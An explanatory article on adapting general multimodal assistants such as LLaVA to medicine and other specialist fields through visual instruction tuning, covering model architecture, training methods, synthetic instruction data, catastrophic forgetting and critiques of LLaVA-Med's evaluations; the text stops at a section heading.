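# Adapting general multimodal assistants to specialist domains by visual instruction tuning, and the risk of forgetting general abilities

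## How a multimodal assistant is built and instruction-tuned

A multimodal assistant is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers requests in text. It acquires much of this ability through visual instruction tuning, which trains it on examples that each consist of an image, a request and the desired answer. The method dates from 2023, and developers soon applied it to specialist fields. They take a finished general assistant and train it further on, for example, radiographs or satellite photographs with questions about them. This further training is called domain adaptation, and the general assistant before it is called the starting model.

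Domain adaptation can raise an assistant's scores in the target domain and lower them elsewhere. A model trained to name skin lesions may become worse at reading charts, or may reply in two words when asked for a long explanation. The way this happens depends on the assistant's components and which of them the training changes.

### From image to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). Its design is simple, with a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

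The vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It divides the image into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The follow-up paper, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that the first LLaVA took images of 224 by 224 pixels. An image of that size has 256 patches, in 16 rows of 16. For each patch, the encoder outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers describing the patch in the context of the whole image.

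The language model cannot use these vectors as they are, because its own input has a different width. Text enters it as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a vector. In LLaMA, the model family that Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, released, that vector holds 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 5,120 in the version with 13 billion weights. LLaVA used Vicuna, a LLaMA model with further training on about 150,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT, as Li (2023), in *Large Multimodal Models*, recounts. The projector closes the gap in width. In the first LLaVA it is a single matrix W, which turns the image features Z into vectors H of the right size:

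H = W · Z

With the 13-billion-weight language model, W has 5,120 × 1,024 entries, about 5.2 million.

The 256 projected vectors then join the tokens of the request in one sequence. The language model passes this sequence through its layers and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

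### The training loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from the desired answer. LLaVA uses the ordinary loss of language models, cross-entropy, and counts it on the answer only. For an answer of n tokens x₁ … xₙ it is:

L = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image, request, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

At each position in the answer, the model receives the image, the request and the correct earlier part of the answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. It includes only the answer tokens, not the image or the request.

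Suppose the image is a slice from a CT scan, the request is "Which organ is this?" and the desired answer is "The liver". Counting the end marker, the answer has three tokens. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, "liver" 0.1 and the end marker 0.8, the loss using natural logarithms is 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.22 = 3.22. Most of it comes from "liver", the word that carries the medical content. The training software calculates how each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. If the probability of "liver" rises to 0.6 and the other two do not change, the loss falls to 1.43.

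Probabilities over the vocabulary add up to one, so raising the probability of "liver" lowers the total probability of the other words. The loss also has no term for anything outside the example, so a weight change that improves this answer lowers the loss even if it worsens the model's description of a street scene.

### The first instruction data

Instruction tuning was already common for text. Li explains that older datasets paired inputs with outputs but left the task implicit, so developers trained a separate model for each task. When each example states its instruction, one model can learn many tasks and can often handle combinations of tasks it wasn't trained on. Little such data existed for images. The web had many image-caption pairs, but the captions weren't written as answers to questions.

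Liu and colleagues filled this gap in a new way when they built LLaVA, by having a text-only version of GPT-4 write the requests and answers. In place of each image, GPT-4 received several captions written by people and a list of objects with the coordinates of their bounding boxes. For a photograph of people loading luggage into a black sport utility vehicle in an underground garage, it used five captions and the boxes to write a question about the type of vehicle, a paragraph describing the scene, and a question about what challenge the people face, with the answer that they must fit all their bags into the car. Apart from the captions, people wrote only a handful of seed examples for each type. The resulting dataset had 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions.

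The method is inexpensive, but the writing model must omit or guess anything the captions and boxes leave out. This does little harm for a garage scene, whereas the interpretation of a specialist image can depend on a detail that its caption never mentions.

The team trained the model in two stages. In the first, they trained only the projector on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that it would turn image features into a form the language model could already process. In the second, they trained the projector and the language model together on the 158,000 instructions. The vision encoder stayed fixed throughout. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical assistant from the same year, adopted this two-stage plan.

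To measure the effect of instruction tuning, Liu and colleagues asked 90 questions about 30 images and had GPT-4 grade the answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4 that worked from human captions and bounding boxes. The fully tuned model reached 85.1% of the reference score, and the model without instruction tuning reached 21.5%. GPT-4 also wrote the training data and the reference answers, so the 85.1% is a poor measure of absolute accuracy, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The model trained only on captions could not do what users asked until it was tuned on a fairly small set of instructions.

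The format of the training examples also affected how the models answered. In their follow-up, Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data contained few of them. InstructBLIP, which was trained partly on question sets with very short answers, replied only "yes" when asked whether a picture was unusual and told to explain in detail. To prevent such clipped replies, Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the short-answer training examples telling the model to answer with a single word or phrase. The model could then learn to answer briefly when given that instruction, rather than whenever it was asked a question. On MME, a benchmark of visual perception, the short-answer data alone raised LLaVA's score from 809.6 to 1,197.0, and the added sentence raised it to 1,323.8.

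### How assistants are built now

The three-part design is still the usual one, but at a far larger scale. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder and a language model connected by a two-layer network, the projector, that merges each block of four neighbouring image features into one vector. As with LLaVA, only the projector is trained at first, but on 67 billion tokens. All the weights are then trained together on roughly two trillion more tokens of image data and plain text. The plain text is included to preserve the model's command of language. The final stages are supervised tuning on worked reasoning, training to imitate stronger models, and reinforcement learning. A developer who adapts such a model to medicine is therefore altering the results of much more training than LLaVA had.

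Some developers train on text and images together from early on instead of joining finished parts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift toward this approach, based on the argument that joining the parts late forces visual information into a space already shaped by language. A few models have no vision encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most of Google's Gemma 4 models have one, with 150 or 550 million weights, but the 12-billion-weight version uses a single matrix to map raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined this version in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* and found that roughly the first 12 of its 48 layers process an image almost independently of the accompanying text. Because those layers do the work of an encoder, developers can't keep the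 encoder fixed simply by leaving a separate component unchanged.

The old recipe is also still used. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, gave vision to GLM 5.2 and 5.3, two large text-only models, by training only a projector of 50 million weights.

### Ways of training a finished model further

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a new, usually much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers token by token, using the loss above. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with checkable answers, *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple reward that is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and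 0 otherwise.

Freezing part of the model means excluding its weights from the updates. The learning rate sets how large each update is. Liu and colleagues used a rate of 0.002 while training only the new projector, and 0.00002, a hundredth of that, once they began updating the language model's existing weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. A weight matrix W₀ of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries. LoRA at rank 16 adds a matrix B of 4,096 by 16 and a matrix A of 16 by 4,096, so that an input x now gives:

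y = W₀x + BAx

A and B together have 131,072 entries, 0.8% of the original. B usually starts at zero (*BaLoRA*, 2026), so the adapted model is initially identical to the starting model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method as a way to save memory. For GPT-3, it cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. It was not designed to protect old abilities. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it to W₀ can change every entry of W₀.

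Replay mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training data, so that the loss again has terms for the abilities worth keeping.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a starting model that gives each possible answer y the probability p(y), and an adapted model that gives it q(y), it is:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

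The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the starting model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the adapted model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. The order of the models matters, and swapping them here gives 0.37. Reinforcement fine-tuning often subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point.

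Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that KL divergence, measured on the new task, determines how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks across its models, methods and datasets. On those figures, KL divergence is a useful warning sign but does not replace testing the old abilities.

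### Why specialist fields are hard, and what adaptation puts at risk

General assistants learn mostly from what is common on the web, where specialist images are rare. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a wider imbalance in visual knowledge, in which a few prominent things appear often and with good descriptions, while most things appear rarely. The model's developers sampled the prominent things even more heavily and included the rare ones in smaller proportions for coverage. This is sensible for a general product, but it leaves very few examples of an unusual tumour or a crop disease.

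A second difficulty is the loss of fine detail. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, the predecessor of Gemma 4, scales every image to 896 by 896 pixels and condenses it to 256 vectors, so each vector represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A radiograph 2,688 pixels wide first shrinks to a third of its width. This may erase a hairline fracture, although a dog in a holiday photograph would still be recognizable. Specialist fields also have their own report formats and standards for a good answer.

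The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists a score of 76.9% for its largest model on MMMU Pro, a test of image questions from many college subjects, and 61.3% on the image part of MedXpertQA, a medical test. The smallest model gets 44.2% and 23.5%. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between a model's two scores does not measure a medical deficit. Comparing the two models' medical scores is more informative, and they suggest that much of what looks like a lack of specialist training in a small model goes away in a larger general one.

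Where a deficit remains, the natural response is to train on the field's own material, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, noted that many researchers had thought such forgetting inevitable, and reduced it in small networks by slowing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) traces it to a dilemma between plasticity and stability. Weights must change for the network to learn, but large changes disrupt what it learned before.

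The dilemma is acute in a multimodal assistant because the weights that learn medicine also carry the general abilities. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) explain in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* that the final state from which the model predicts a token is the sum of its input and the contributions of every layer. A change to any layer therefore feeds directly into the prediction, for medical and everyday images alike.

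Training only the projector leaves the language model frozen, so its existing abilities cannot drift, as Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) point out in *Projector Is All You Train*. They used this method to teach models to handle three-dimensional shapes, with strong results, but they were adding a new kind of input. In an assistant that already accepts images, ordinary photographs pass through the same projector as radiographs, so retraining it can still damage general vision. The frozen language model also learns nothing new about the diseases in those radiographs.

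## Adaptation in two stages: captions first, then instructions

In *LLaVA-Med*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft adapted LLaVA to medicine by repeating its two training stages with biomedical data. The first stage used captions from biomedical articles, and the second used conversations about medical images. They tested the assistant after each stage and found that the first stage alone made it worse.

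### Fifteen million figures from PubMed Central

Both stages draw on PMC-15M, a collection of image-caption pairs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*BiomedCLIP*, 2023) built it from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. In June 2022 the archive offered 4.4 million full-text articles for download. The team's software matched each figure with its caption and dropped articles without figures or with faulty files. This left 15,282,336 pairs from more than 3 million articles. The collection is about 40 times the size of MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of 377,110 chest X-rays.

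The collection contains X-rays, tissue slides and microscope images, but also charts, tables and diagrams. Half of the images are composite figures, with several panels under one caption. The captions may also leave out findings that a hospital report would mention. When Zhang and colleagues used PMC-15M figures as stand-ins for 980 hospital chest X-rays, the method did well on several findings but poorly on enlarged hearts. They suspected that incomplete captions caused the poor results.

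The same team trained a vision encoder, BiomedCLIP, on these pairs and compared it with PubMedCLIP, an older encoder made by further training OpenAI's CLIP on 80,000 radiology pairs. PubMedCLIP was worse than the original CLIP at matching biomedical figures with their captions, apparently because training on radiology had weakened its performance on other kinds of biomedical images. Zhang and colleagues blamed the narrow training data and named catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause.

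### The training data for each stage

For the first stage, Li and colleagues took 600,000 image-caption pairs from PMC-15M and added to each a request to describe the image, drawn from a list of phrasings such as "Describe the image concisely." The request asked for a short description if the caption had fewer than 30 words, and for a detailed one otherwise. The desired answer was the original caption.

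The team trained only the projector on these examples. With the 7-billion-weight language model they mainly used, the projector is a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, with about 4.2 million entries, or 0.06% of the assistant's weights. The team wanted to connect the image features of unfamiliar things, such as a stained tissue section, to words the language model already had.

For the second stage, the team kept only figures with a single plot and sampled 60,000 of five kinds: chest X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans, microscope images of tissue, and images of organs or tissue as seen with the naked eye. As with LLaVA, a text-only GPT-4 wrote a conversation about each figure from its caption, without the image. Since some captions are too short to support good questions, the researchers also gave GPT-4 the sentences in the article that cite the figure.

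The team instructed GPT-4 to write as if it could see the image. It had to present its information as being "in the image", avoid words such as "caption" and "mentioned", and leave out specific names, dates and numbers that might reveal the text as the source. It also had to avoid overconfidence and refer users to a health professional. Experts did not revise the conversations, but the team filtered them with a growing list of keywords because early versions contained many invented details.

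The instruction to hide the source is a weak point because it changes how a statement is worded but not where it came from. If physicians learned something from a biopsy and put it in the caption, the assistant may learn to state it as if it were visible in the picture.

The researchers made three datasets this way: 10,000 conversations from captions alone, 60,000 from captions alone, and 60,000 from captions and citing sentences. *BIOMEDICA* (Lozano and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a larger collection, with more than 24 million pairs and 30 million references to figures from 6 million articles. *Beyond Captions* (2026) describes a training method that still uses the text around the figure as well as its caption.

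### A chest CT scan as an example

Li and colleagues print one conversation with its source text. The figure is a chest CT scan of a 54-year-old woman with back pain, from Pringle and Wyatt (2006), *The appropriate use of radiography in clinical practice*. According to the caption, it shows a large cavitating (hollow) lesion in the right upper lobe of the lung, with likely extension into the chest wall, suspected enlarged lymph nodes, and "the primary malignant lesion in this patient". According to a sentence in the article, the lesion is in the posterior part of the lobe.

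From this text GPT-4 wrote three questions and answers. Their main statements have different origins, and the image could support only some of them:

| Statement in the conversation | Where it came from | Could the image confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion is at the back of the right upper lobe | The caption gives the lobe, and the citing sentence adds "posterior" | Yes |
| It is likely extending into the chest wall | The caption | Partly: contact with the wall can be visible, but "likely" is the physicians' judgement |
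| It has a hollow space inside | The caption's word "cavitating", which GPT-4 explained | Yes |
| Tissue death can cause the hollow | GPT-4's general knowledge | No |
| Infections, autoimmune diseases and cancers can all cause such lesions | GPT-4's general knowledge | No |
| The lesion suggests cancer | The caption, which states cancer as a fact | Only as a suspicion |
| A biopsy or other test is needed to confirm cancer | GPT-4's general knowledge, in line with its instructions to be cautious | No |

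The caption could state the cancer as certain because it was based on more than this scan. An MRI had already shown a destroyed vertebra in the lower back, and the physicians identified a small-cell lung cancer that had spread to the skeleton. GPT-4 handled this rather well by changing the caption's certainty to a suspicion. But it never mentioned the lymph nodes, which a radiologist might have looked for in the image.

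The training loss counts all of these statements equally, whether or not the image contains evidence for them. Where it contains none, the model can lower its loss only by learning which words usually come next. After enough examples like this one, it may mention cancer whenever it detects a hollow lesion, because published case reports tend to do so. The conversation also teaches useful facts, such as what "cavitating" means and when to recommend a biopsy, but text alone could have taught these equally well.

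### Cost, and the claim that the method suits other fields

The first stage took 6.8 hours for one pass through the 600,000 captions. The second took 8.0 hours for three passes through the 60,000 conversations. Both ran on eight Nvidia A100 chips, for a total of under 15 hours, or about 118 chip-hours. These figures exclude the cost of having GPT-4 write the data and the hours spent on earlier versions.

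Li and colleagues argue that the procedure would also suit other fields, such as gaming and education, but they tested only medicine. The training itself could plausibly transfer, since nothing in it is specific to medicine. Finding the data would be harder, because the method needs a large stock of images paired with informative text, and many fields have no counterpart to PubMed Central.

### The chat test

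To test the assistant in conversation, the researchers set aside 50 image-caption pairs and prepared 193 questions about them. GPT-4 wrote 143 of the questions in the same way as the training conversations. The other 50 asked for a detailed description and came from a fixed list.

The scoring followed LLaVA's test. The assistant answered from the image, while GPT-4 answered from text, in this case the caption and the sentences citing the image. GPT-4 then scored both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, with access to that text. The reported result is the assistant's score as a percentage of GPT-4's, so if the assistant gets 4 and GPT-4 gives itself 8, the result is 50.

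| Model | Conversation (143) | Description (50) | Overall (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, the starting model | 39.4 | 26.2 | 36.1 |
| After stage 1 only | 22.6 | 25.2 | 23.3 |
| Both stages, 10,000 conversations | 42.4 | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Both stages, 60,000 conversations | 53.7 | 36.9 | 49.4 |
| Both stages, 60,000 with citing sentences | 55.1 | 36.4 | 50.2 |

The first 10,000 conversations raised the score by 16.6 points over stage 1 alone, and increasing the number to 60,000 added another 9.5. Including the citing sentences added only 0.8 points, and the description score fell slightly. With 193 questions and no error margins, a gain of 0.8 is too small to establish a benefit. The final model improved on LLaVA for every kind of image, with a gain of 18.9 points for organs and tissue seen with the naked eye and 7.0 for MRI scans.

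GPT-4 wrote the reference answers without seeing the images, so LLaVA-Med's score of 50.2 does not mean that it is half as good as GPT-4 at interpreting medical images. The reference answers can even include details that no image could show. In its answer about one chest X-ray, GPT-4 wrote that the image was taken on the second day of the patient's admission, a detail that came from the caption.

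The developers judged their own examples loosely, as the same X-ray shows. Its caption mentions one device, a breathing tube. LLaVA-Med's answer was that the patient appeared to have several devices, which might include breathing tubes and two kinds of catheter. Li and colleagues present this as a precise answer. Its vocabulary was clearly more medical than that of LLaVA's answer, which described a ribcage with wires coming out of it, but it listed several possibilities instead of identifying the tube.

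### Why captions alone made the assistant worse

After the first stage, the assistant scored 23.3, compared with 36.1 for the model it started from. Li and colleagues explain that it was trained on only one kind of request, to describe an image, and so lost its ability to follow others. Their results fit this explanation, since the score fell only from 26.2 to 25.2 on description requests but from 39.4 to 22.6 on conversation questions.

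The team's tests on medical VQA point the same way. They used three sets of questions, with both open questions and closed ones, which offer a fixed choice such as yes or no. On the closed questions of the VQA-RAD set, LLaVA scored 59.2% before any further training and 12.5% after the first stage. Always answering "yes" should score far more than 12.5% if the answers are anywhere near balanced, so the assistant can't have been choosing wrongly between yes and no that often by accident. It must usually have written something else, most likely a caption. On the open questions of the same set, the score fell much less, from 20.7 to 15.3.

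The language model was frozen throughout this first stage, so all the damage came from a change to the projector. The projector processes only the image, but the vectors it produces share one sequence with the user's request and can influence the answer just as words do. Because the correct response in this stage was always a caption, training could lower the loss by shifting the image vectors in a direction that makes caption-like text more likely, whatever the user asks.

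Nobody has shown that this is exactly what happened in LLaVA-Med, but a related observation supports it. Li reports that training only the projector of the original LLaVA on conversations is enough to make the assistant chat, although it takes longer. A projector can evidently change how an assistant behaves as well as what it recognizes.

The ability also came back quickly. Training for three passes through 10,000 conversations raised the VQA-RAD closed score from 12.5% to 57.4%, close to where LLaVA had started. Longer caption training was harder to undo. When the team trained the projector for three passes through the captions instead of one, then used the same 10,000 conversations, the average over the three VQA sets was 35.5 instead of 39.1.

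This leaves open whether the caption stage is worth having. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Li and colleagues compared several ways of running the stage, as well as skipping it, each followed by training on the 10,000 conversations. Skipping it gave an average score of 40.6, against 39.1 with the usual projector training. The best variant scored 41.0. It also trained the language model on the captions and removed the request to describe the image, which made the model less likely to associate instructions with captions.

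The differences are small, even though the first stage took nearly half of the training time, and the paper concludes that this stage is optional when the starting model is LLaVA. It still recommends the stage for a new combination of encoder and language model, which has no trained projector, and for fields with many images of a kind that LLaVA knows little about.

### Results on medical question sets

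The answers in the three VQA sets do not depend on GPT-4. VQA-RAD has 3,515 questions that clinicians wrote about 315 radiology images. SLAKE has more than 7,000 questions by physicians about 642 radiology images, and PathVQA has 32,799 questions about 4,998 pathology images.

The researchers report accuracy for closed questions and recall for open ones. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the assistant's answer. If the reference is "right upper lobe" and the assistant replies "in the upper lobe of the left lung", it scores two out of three despite naming the wrong lung. Recall also doesn't penalize extra words, which favors long answers.

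Without any training on these sets, LLaVA averaged 35.2 and LLaVA-Med 41.2. The team then fine-tuned both models on each set's own training questions:

| Model and passes through the training questions | VQA-RAD open / closed | SLAKE open / closed | PathVQA open / closed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 3 passes | 50.0 / 65.1 | 78.2 / 63.2 | 7.7 / 63.2 | 54.6 |
| LLaVA-Med, 3 passes | 55.5 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 64.2 | 35.9 / 89.2 | 65.3 |
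| LLaVA-Med, 15 passes | 61.5 / 84.2 | 83.1 / 85.3 | 38.0 / 91.2 | 73.9 |

The paper's main comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ by 19.3 points. But LLaVA-Med was trained for five times as many passes through the questions as the other model. With three passes each, the difference is 10.7 points, and over 80% of it comes from PathVQA. On the closed questions of VQA-RAD and SLAKE, the two models score within 1.5 points of each other.

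LLaVA's score on the open PathVQA questions fell from 8.7 before fine-tuning to 7.7 after three passes through almost 20,000 PathVQA questions. The lack of improvement after that much training probably reflects a poor training run. LLaVA-Med's scores on these questions were also unstable, at 11.2 after one pass and 35.9 after three. The reported LLaVA result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence for the largest part of the difference.

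Two of the paper's general statements are also inconsistent with its numbers. Li and colleagues write that LLaVA-Med's advantage is larger without fine-tuning than with it, but by their averages the advantage is 6.0 points without fine-tuning and 10.7 with it. They also write that a larger language model improves results when the system isn't fine-tuned, but their 13-billion-parameter version averaged 40.3, slightly less than the smaller version's 41.2.

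The best versions of LLaVA-Med beat earlier specialist systems on the closed questions of VQA-RAD and PathVQA and on the open questions of SLAKE, but remained well behind on the open questions of the other two sets. Many of the older systems chose from a list of answers found in the training data, which is an easier task. Replacing LLaVA's general vision encoder with BiomedCLIP raised the average after nine passes from 73.9 to 75.4, a modest gain for an encoder trained on all of PMC-15M.

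VQA-RAD is also a weak test of how well a model handles new images. Zhang and colleagues point out that its test images also appear in its training set, with different questions. The training set uses 313 of the 315 images and the test set uses 203, so a model fine-tuned on VQA-RAD has already been trained on at least 201 of the test images. SLAKE uses separate images for training and testing.

### The judge and the missing tests

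GPT-4 wrote the training conversations, and for the chat test it wrote most of the questions and the reference answers, then graded the results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to favour their own answers. They argue that the ranking should still hold because every assistant was compared with the same GPT-4 answers, and that the bias would make LLaVA-Med look worse than it is.

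That reply covers GPT-4's preference for its own text, but GPT-4 may also prefer text from models trained on its output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with newer models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of two smaller models were trained on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these copies against each other. The study measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student, the copy trained on its answers, exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, this excess averaged 24% for one of the smaller models and 28% for the other. Between GPT-4o and LLaMA, it was close to zero. The bias is real but varies with the pair of judges, so there is no standard correction to subtract from LLaVA-Med's scores.

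LLaVA was also trained on GPT-4's writing, so some of the bias should cancel out between the two assistants. But LLaVA-Med had the advantage of training on conversations generated by the same process as most of the test questions. GPT-4 also judged the answers without seeing the images, so it could not confirm a correct detail that was missing from the caption. The VQA results, which rely on answers written by people, still support the same ranking, with the model after stage 1 the worst, LLaVA second and LLaVA-Med the best. The gain is smaller on VQA, at 6 points compared with 14 in the chat test, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

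Outside tests have been less favourable. *OmniMedVQA* (2024) confirmed that medical tuning improved on LLaVA but ranked LLaVA-Med last among the medical assistants it compared, and attributed the low ranking partly to instruction data made from text alone. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) showed models an image with two captions, one of them made incorrect by a randomly substituted medical term. None of the four medical models tested, including LLaVA-Med, could reliably pick the correct caption.

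Li and colleagues report scores only for medical images, not for ordinary photographs or the 90 general questions that LLaVA's developers had used a few months earlier. Running that test before and after adaptation would have directly measured any loss of general ability from medical training. In its description of a later version, Microsoft cites the narrow set of biomedical tasks used in the evaluation as a reason not to use the model in any clinical setting.

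There is little evidence about LLaVA-Med's general abilities. Li and colleagues noticed that it tended to bring biomedical background into its answers when they tested it on other fields, but they do not report how often. It also correctly answered a question in Chinese about a CT scan, although its medical training data contained no Chinese conversations. They attribute this to the language model's earlier training, so at least some of LLaVA's knowledge survived both stages.

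## Making instruction data from a specialist image collection

Specialist image collections usually come with captions, reports or labels, but rarely with questions and answers. Developers have produced these in several ways, each of which introduces different errors. LLaVA-Med used a text-only model to write them from captions. Other projects have used fixed rules, a model that receives the image as well as the caption, or an open model trained to write tasks.

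### Four ways to write the tasks

The cheapest way to make instruction data is to apply fixed rules. LLaVA-Chef, a cooking assistant, was trained on tasks made this way from recipes in the Recipe1M collection. *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a photograph of chicken nuggets is paired with a request for the dish's name, ingredients and cooking method. The desired answer is the full recipe, copied word for word. It is faithful to the source, but it includes details that nobody could tell from a photograph, such as the oven temperature of 400 degrees Fahrenheit. Human graders gave such tasks 98.7 out of 100 for accuracy and 20.9 for their use of the domain knowledge in the image.

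Rules can also produce questions that make little sense. PathVQA's pathology questions were generated automatically from textbook captions, without a language model. Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PathOPEN*, removed very short questions and most images that did not show stained tissue, then had five pathologists grade a sample of the rest. The pathologists could not grade 17 to 18% of the open questions or 17 of the 50 yes/no questions, because they could not understand the question or image or could not make a judgement from them. Only one pathologist graded each question, and the share found ungradable varied widely between graders, so the percentages are rough. Among questions that two other pathologists had written by hand, about 1% of the open ones and none of the yes/no ones were ungradable.

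A text-only language model writes more natural questions, but it has to guess what the image looks like. *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three CT slices of a patient's head after surgery. Given only the caption, GPT-4 described the three slices as one "slide" and repeated the caption's comparisons with an earlier scan that is not in the figure. Given only the image, GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, reported contrast agent in two slices, although the caption says that the scan used none. With both image and caption, GPT-4V described the slices correctly but still mentioned a "previously noted" swelling of the brain's fluid spaces, which could only have come from the text.

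Chen and colleagues used this third method to make PubMedVision. They merged three collections of PubMed figures and kept images that were at least 336 by 336 pixels and had at least five medical terms in the caption. They used a classifier with 91% accuracy to remove charts and other non-medical images, and also removed figures with near-identical captions. This left 914,960 items, each a single image or a group of images from one figure. They gave GPT-4V each item with its caption and the sentences citing it. GPT-4V wrote descriptions, questions and answers, which became 647,031 description tasks and the same number of question tasks.

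To compare the methods, the team described the same 60,000 samples in four ways and added each version to the second training stage of a LLaVA-type assistant. The average scores on four medical question sets were:

| Added descriptions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| Original captions | 50.5 |
| GPT-4V, from the image alone | 51.4 |
| GPT-4, from the text alone | 53.3 |
| GPT-4V, from image and text | 54.2 |

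The caption contributes most of the useful knowledge, but only after a model has rewritten it. Giving that model the image as well adds 0.9 points. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains of 0.55 and 0.74 points for two sizes of model. The full PubMedVision set beat LLaVA-Med's data by much more, 62.7 to 55.6, but it had 11 times as many instructions, so the gap can't be attributed only to showing the model the image.

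Models make mistakes in captions even when they have access to the image. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1.4 million captions that Google's Gemini wrote for remote sensing images. A manual check found 10.9% incorrect.

GPT-4V and Gemini run on their owners' servers, which is a problem for a hospital that is not allowed to send its images elsewhere. The fourth method avoids this by training an open model to write the tasks locally. This model has less knowledge of the field and so makes more errors, which the developers need a way to remove.

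### Size, source and licence of current collections

Collections vary greatly in size, partly because their developers count different things:

| Collection | Size | Source of the images | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOMEDICA (medicine) | 24.1 million image-caption pairs | 5.1 million open-access articles | Each article's own licence |
| PubMedVision (medicine) | 1.29 million tasks, 914,960 images | PubMed articles | MIT licence for the part that Cheng and colleagues used |
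| MedSynVQA (medicine) | 13,087 questions, 14,803 images | BIOMEDICA | Open access |
| GMAI-VL-5.5M (medicine) | About 5.5 million questions | 13 kinds of medical imaging | Not public |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 32,799 questions, 4,998 images | Textbooks | Open access |
| PathOPEN (pathology) | 623 questions, 229 images | Hospital and teaching cases | Public, with patient identifiers removed |
| Falcon SFT (remote sensing) | About 78 million tasks, 5.6 million images | 67 existing datasets | Built from open datasets |

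Falcon SFT has about 14 tasks per image. As Ma and colleagues note, its developers worked within predefined task templates, so a model may learn far fewer different things from it than its 78 million tasks suggest. By contrast, two pathologists spent three months collecting PathOPEN's 157 cases and wrote the questions themselves. Larger pathology collections exist, and *A Versatile Pathology Co-pilot via Reasoning Enhanced Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) lists 1,017,712 training samples from one of them, Quilt-1M.

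A large collection may also contain little of what a developer needs. After *Beyond Captions* filtered BIOMEDICA for quality and relevance, plots and charts still made up 51.2% of the remaining tokens, and clinical images only 7.5%.

Collections often contain material under different licences. According to *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (2025), BIOMEDICA records the licence of the article behind each image, so users can select the records they may redistribute. The pathology training set of *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026) combines 19,422 visual examples with 13,095 questions and answers from public datasets, and its release is to specify the terms of each source. The annotations in *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a remote sensing test, are under the permissive CC BY 4.0 licence, but the images remain under their original terms. Cheng and colleagues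 list their two PubMed Central collections under the MIT licence, but that label does not determine the terms of every figure in them.

Developers can also screen whole datasets for quality. In *InfiMed-Foundation*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model grade 500 samples from each of their medical datasets on five criteria defined with medical professionals, including accuracy and the match between image and text. They dropped several datasets, including VQA-Med-2019 and the chest X-ray set IU-Xray. PathVQA is not among the datasets they name as dropped, even though it contains questions that pathologists could not grade, so screening by a model does not replace review by a specialist.

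### How AdaMLLM's developers made their tasks

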